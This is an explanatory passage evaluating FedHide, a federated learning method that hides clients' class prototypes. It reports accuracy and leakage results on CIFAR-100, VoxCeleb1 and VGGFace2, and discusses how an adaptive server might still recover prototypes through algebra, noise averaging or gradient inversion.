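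The paper measures leakage by giving an attacker every client's true prototypes. The attacker matches each substitute to the true prototype closest to it in direction, and the leakage is the share of correct matches. Leakage would be 100% if clients sent their true prototypes, and 1% if the attacker guessed at random among 100 clients.

The tests used 100 clients with one CIFAR-100 class each, 1,211 speakers from VoxCeleb1 and 8,631 people's faces from VGGFace2. For voices and faces, the table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to accept strangers as often as it rejects the right person. The baseline is FedAwS, an earlier method in which clients send true prototypes to the server.

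| What clients send | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Leakage | VoxCeleb1 error | Leakage | VGGFace2 error | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prototype (FedAwS) | 57.8% | 100% | 12.3% | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.1 | 46.5% | 98.2% | 14.9% | 99.3% | 12.4% | 93.8% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.5 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.4% |
| FedHide, α = 0.1, K = 10 (20 for faces) | 57.5% | 39.2% | 11.9% | 27.8% | 10.5% | 18.9% |
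| FedHide, α = 0.01, K = 20 (50 for faces) | 57.6% | 4.3% | 15.0% | 0.8% | 12.9% | 0.2% |

By this measure, FedHide is much better than random noise. At its most private setting, it kept almost all of the accuracy on CIFAR-100, though the error rates for voices and faces rose by about three percentage points. Other clients can still use a substitute made from neighbours to work out roughly which region to avoid, whereas random noise can point in any direction.

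But the attacker assumed by the measure doesn't use the formula. FedHide's mixing involves no randomness, and the server knows the substitutes it sent in the previous round. If the server also had everyone's true prototypes, it could compute the substitute each person would send and look for an exact match, which should identify nearly everyone. For faces, the server could approximate the true prototypes by running public photographs through the shared encoder, though the matches would be less certain.

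Even an attacker without the true prototypes may be able to recover them. In the example, subtracting 0.9 × (1, 0) from the mixture (0.96, 0.08) leaves (0.06, 0.08), and dividing by 0.1 gives the true prototype, (0.6, 0.8). Rescaling hides the mixture's original length, but only two lengths give a prototype of length 1. One gives the true prototype, and the other gives (−0.72, 0.69), which the attacker can reject because it points away from its supposed neighbours.

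The attacker also has to work out which neighbours the client used. With 99 other clients and vectors of 512 numbers, this means solving a linear system with more equations than unknowns, so the attacker can probably identify them. The FedHide paper acknowledges that an adaptive attacker might recover true prototypes by solving such equations, and that the method has no formal privacy guarantee.

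The noise results are optimistic too, because the measure covers only the last round. Each CIFAR-100 client takes part in about 10,000 rounds. Once a client's prototype stops changing much, the server could remove most of the noise by averaging many noisy copies.

FedHide clients also send model updates. In the experiments, each update came from a single training step on 16 of one person's images or recordings, so the server received the gradient for that small batch. The step moves the person's embeddings towards the true prototype, so the update contains information about the prototype that the substitute is meant to hide.

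The paper tested gradient inversion on four CIFAR-100 images. With a trained model, the reconstructions had an average LPIPS (higher means less similar to the original) of 0.64 when the client used its true prototype and 0.65 to 0.76 with FedHide. The attack may have been weak, since an attacker could search for the true prototype and the image together. Secure aggregation could hide the individual updates, because the server only averages them.
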